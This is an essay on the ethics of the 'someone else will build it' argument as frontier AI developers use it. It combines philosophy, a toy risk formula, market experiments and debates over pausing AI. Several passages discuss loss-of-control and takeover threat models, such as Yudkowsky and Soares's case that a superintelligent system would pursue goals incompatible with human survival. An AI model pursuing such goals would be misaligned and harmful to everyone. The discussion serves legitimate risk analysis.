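In his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Polish translation: Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover thought this excuse usually left out some effects of the choice. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something useful that his replacement probably wouldn't have done. His refusal may make the field less respectable, and he can campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to deceive his colleagues every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

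Glover admitted that these side effects may be small for an obscure scientist, since few people have Bertrand Russell's influence. A frontier developer does have that kind of influence. If rivals watch a company closely enough to copy its safety practices, they would also notice if it refused to build, so its advocates have to count both effects.

Williams objected to the consequentialist method itself. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) identifies two complaints: that utilitarianism makes people responsible for what others do, and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. George has built his life around certain convictions, and a utilitarian would treat them as one more factor to weigh. Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, but will free nineteen if a visitor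 called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but objected that a utilitarian finds the choice too easy.

Glover distrusted this kind of scruple. He discussed a line from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a brave person can let a lie rule the world but refuse to help it. Glover replied that other people often suffer when we keep our own hands clean, as the nineteen prisoners would if Jim declined. Integrity can also be a reason to take a distasteful job. MacAskill points out that Friedrich Engels spent years in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. An engineer whose deepest commitment is to making AI safe could join a frontier developer in the same spirit, but a colleague who thinks nobody should build such systems could not.

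Thousands of airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, so the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed at home. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that each is still accountable because he knowingly joined in. By the same reasoning, an AI company that joins a race shares responsibility for where the race leads, even if its own models never hurt anyone. That doesn't make joining wrong, because Schindler was complicit too and did far more good than harm. But the company has to justify taking part, and "someone else would have done it" isn't enough. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the airmen shared a goal, whereas AI companies are trying to beat each other.

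Glover reached a similar result without leaving consequentialism. He imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit noticeably harms any villager this time, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that when harms add up, each contributor is responsible for a share of the total, however small. This principle applies well to speeding up a race, where each release may bring dangerous systems forward by only a few days. It doesn't apply to George, because his refusal would leave the number of weapons scientists unchanged.

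### Putting numbers on it

Amodei makes a consequentialist claim for his company: by building AI carefully, Anthropic could leave the world in less danger than if the company had never been founded. A simple formula shows what would have to be true. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the careful company stays out. If it enters, the risk becomes

[k·q + (1 − k)·r·(1 − m)]·(1 + a)

Here k is the company's share of the frontier, q is the risk from its own systems, m is the proportion by which the company's example cuts its rivals' risk, and a is the proportion by which the faster race raises everyone's risk.

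Suppose r is 10%, q is 5%, k is 0.25 and m is 0.1. The part in square brackets is then 1.25% + 6.75% = 8%. Entry lowers the risk only if 8% × (1 + a) is less than 10%, so a must be below 25%. The table shows how that limit changes when one or two of these invented numbers change.

| Change to the example | Entry lowers risk only if a is below |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 25% |
| Rivals improve by 30% (m = 0.3) | 54% |
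| Rivals don't improve (m = 0) | 14% |
| The entrant has a tenth of the frontier (k = 0.1) | 16% |
| The entrant is no safer than its rivals (q = 10%) | 8% |
| The entrant is no safer and rivals don't improve | 0% |

Of these quantities, k is the easiest to estimate, for example from computing power. Nobody can measure q or r, but the limit on a depends only on their ratio, and experts could at least compare two companies' precautions. We know least about m and a. Rivals adopted safety practices partly in response to governments and their own accidents, so it's hard to tell how much a leader's example influenced them. To estimate a, we would need to know how much faster the race has become and how much danger each lost month adds, and nobody has good figures for either. The plausible values lie on both sides of the limit, so we can't use the formula to decide whether any real company should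 have entered.

The formula also treats the careful company as taking the place of less careful ones. George does keep the keener man out of the laboratory. But when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI carried on without them. If any developer could cause a catastrophe independently, a new one adds a risk of its own. Suppose that the rivals' combined risk is 10%, and that a very careful entrant carries a risk of 1% and cuts theirs to 9%. The total is then

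1 − (0.91 × 0.99) ≈ 9.9%

Nearly all the benefit has gone, and a race that raised the risk by even 1% of its value would cancel the rest.

Because only the ratio of q to r matters, a very dangerous company can also pass the test. A developer with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe passes as easily as one with a 4% chance if, in each case, the rivals are twice as dangerous. Many people would say that nobody may build something that dangerous, whatever their competitors do, and philosophers who appeal to integrity or complicity can explain why. A strict consequentialist has to accept the result or deny that the rivals are unstoppable.

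### A race that everyone calls inevitable

Several developers have used this reasoning, one after another. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. According to Fortune (2023), Musk hoped it would be a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic as a more careful alternative, and in 2023 Musk started xAI. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman were racing each other to build a safe version of AI because they both believed AI could wipe out humanity.

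Each founder had a point about the existing developers, but each new company also gave the next founder another rival to worry about. In a hypothetical case, three companies can each build a dangerous system. One company's refusal would delay the system by a month, but if all three refused, it would be delayed by ten years. Each can truthfully say that its own refusal would achieve almost nothing, but they are still wrong to call the system inevitable, just as the bandits were wrong to think they had done no harm.

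The early history of large language models offers some evidence on how inevitable they were. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but he thought OpenAI should build larger models as fast as it could and delay releasing them. Hao found that other companies and investors didn't spend on this scale until ChatGPT showed it could pay. This suggests people who expected the technology to come anyway brought it forward, perhaps by years. It doesn't suggest they could have prevented it, because Google's researchers had invented the underlying design and were already building chatbots.

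Governments can reason in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) describes a panel of experts who seemed to suggest that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones. The head of a company that makes AI for offensive targeting told the audience that "we're the peace activists". Almost everyone who builds a dangerous technology considers themselves responsible, so a rule that lets responsible parties build it restrains hardly anyone.

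### Who gains from believing it

People who say "someone else will" often profit if others accept the argument. The British government used it to defend arms sales in 2002, under Tony Blair, and again in 2016, when Boris Johnson was a minister. Profiting from an argument doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to ask whether people would find it as convincing if it cost them money.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, tested how the belief that someone else will act anyway affects behavior. Five buyers and five sellers traded for money, and each trade canceled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could make only one trade, so someone who refused could usually reduce the number of trades. There, 16% tried to make trades that would earn them almost nothing. In another market, any trader could supply everyone, so a refusal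 would change nothing, and 83% tried to make such trades.

Participants rated trading about equally inappropriate in every market, so they hadn't decided that it was fine. Traders were also more active when the researchers led them to believe that more of the others were, and an earlier version of the paper, *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020), found that people ended up too pessimistic about each other's morals. If AI developers make the same mistake, each may see its rivals' haste as a sign that they don't care about safety, when the rivals are only responding to everyone else's haste.

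A clear norm may weaken the excuse that someone else will build it. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reported results consistent with people relying on this excuse less when a social norm plainly condemns the selfish act. The results from Ziegler and colleagues are less encouraging, since their traders broke a norm they accepted. Neither experiment closely resembles the choice facing a careful developer, because the traders could do nothing to reduce the harm. Someone who enters a market to limit its damage has a better argument than someone who enters only for the money, though outsiders may struggle to tell them apart.

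Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally. He accepted shares in the company anyway, partly because of how much he could donate. He acknowledged that staff who hold shares could lose a lot of money by choosing safety, and said he would keep the decision under review.

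One of his new colleagues replied that owning shares barely affected his own judgment. A reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem when judging whether a model is safe, but they are less help in deciding whether the company should exist.

### What else a careful company could do

The formula compares building with doing nothing, but people who decline to build can reduce the risk in other ways. Suppose a careful group could lower the risk from 10% to 9% by working from outside. In the original example, entry would then have to bring the risk below 9%, and the limit on a would fall from 25% to 12.5%. If outside work could lower the risk to 8%, no acceleration would be acceptable.

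One alternative to building frontier models is to do safety research outside the companies that build them. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety work needs frontier models, but outsiders can now closely study downloadable models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones. They have much less money for computing, though, and mostly can't study how a leading company trains its newest system.

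Public pressure can be effective. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the concerns of people building the technology and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. His resignation illustrates Glover's point about principled refusal, but people listened to Coxon partly because he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. His warning might have carried less weight if nobody careful had ever worked there.

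Legislation could bind every company in a country, including those that ignore public pressure, but it is slow. Amodei has compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A company that holds off on building in the hope of a law may wait through several generations of models.

A developer that is already building could also promise to stop if every other leading developer verifiably stopped. The promise wouldn't slow it down while the others refused, and it would give each of them a reason to think stopping wouldn't be futile. It would also answer Mowshowitz's question about whether a company builds only because others will. The hard parts would be arranging inspections and dealing with new entrants.

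### The case for slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, partly because they assumed that a valuable technology can't be stopped. Societies have delayed or given up many things that looked valuable, including some medical research. Slowing AI also doesn't require a perfect worldwide agreement. Researchers can choose other projects, funders can be more selective about what they fund, and people can persuade each other that the danger is real.

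Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race at all. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gains something. If the first powerful AI would probably destroy its builder along with everyone else, winning is worthless, and a country that understood this would have no reason to race even if its rival did. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes the related argument that countries race because they assume they could control the result.

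*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country has an urgent reason to race only if powerful AI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage and others are rushing to build it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

The usual reply to Grace is that a partial slowdown holds back the careful people, because they are the ones who listen. She could answer that they include many of the field's best researchers, whose absence would slow everyone. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on how hard careful people are to replace. MacAskill's example of the charity worker shows that this can vary a lot from job to job.

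### The case against anyone building

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a simpler objection in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what goals a system ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival and be able to achieve them, and that nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. They therefore call for an international treaty to limit and monitor large collections of AI chips, with military force as a last resort against countries that defy it.

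They think q is about equal to r and m is about zero, since no precaution that a company could now copy would work. On that view, entry can't lower the risk, and any acceleration raises it. A careful builder is no better than a careless one, so "someone else will build it" is a reason to stop the others.

Amodei disputes the premise, arguing in a January 2026 essay that the most pessimistic accounts rest on a hidden assumption that an AI system will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models are psychologically more complicated. Readers of Mowshowitz's review objected that the pessimists carefully argue for this claim rather than assume it. Current models mostly act like helpful assistants, which gives Amodei some support. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to appear in far more capable systems, so good behavior now is weak evidence against their view. Anthropic itself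 warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look harmless until late.

### Whether a pause is feasible

In the same January essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Amodei called humanity's transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". In November he still thought a pause was infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone for years, but a much weaker one against a joint pause that includes China, where the difficulty is verification. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program shows how badly an agreement without inspections can fail. Large AI training runs need enormous data centers, which should be easier to find than a few laboratories, though inspectors would still have to know what the chips were doing.

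Amodei does want some coordination with China. His plan includes safety talks while the United States keeps its restrictions on exporting advanced chips, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and leaves more room to slow down. If governments can agree to pace AI development, as Amodei hopes, a pause would need more of the same cooperation, so it depends on how much they would accept. Leading developers influence that when they describe the race as unstoppable.

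Amodei's remaining defense is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Anthropic set itself a demanding standard for this in 2023, when it wrote that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. It added that in a nearly pessimistic scenario its role could include "halting AI progress in the meantime".

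Speaking for himself in an interview that a reader quoted in reply to Carlsmith, Holden Karnofsky said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish, and he would ask whether other companies or governments would respond or would laugh and carry on. So "someone else will build it" could still be the deciding argument in the uncertain cases, which are likely to be the most common.
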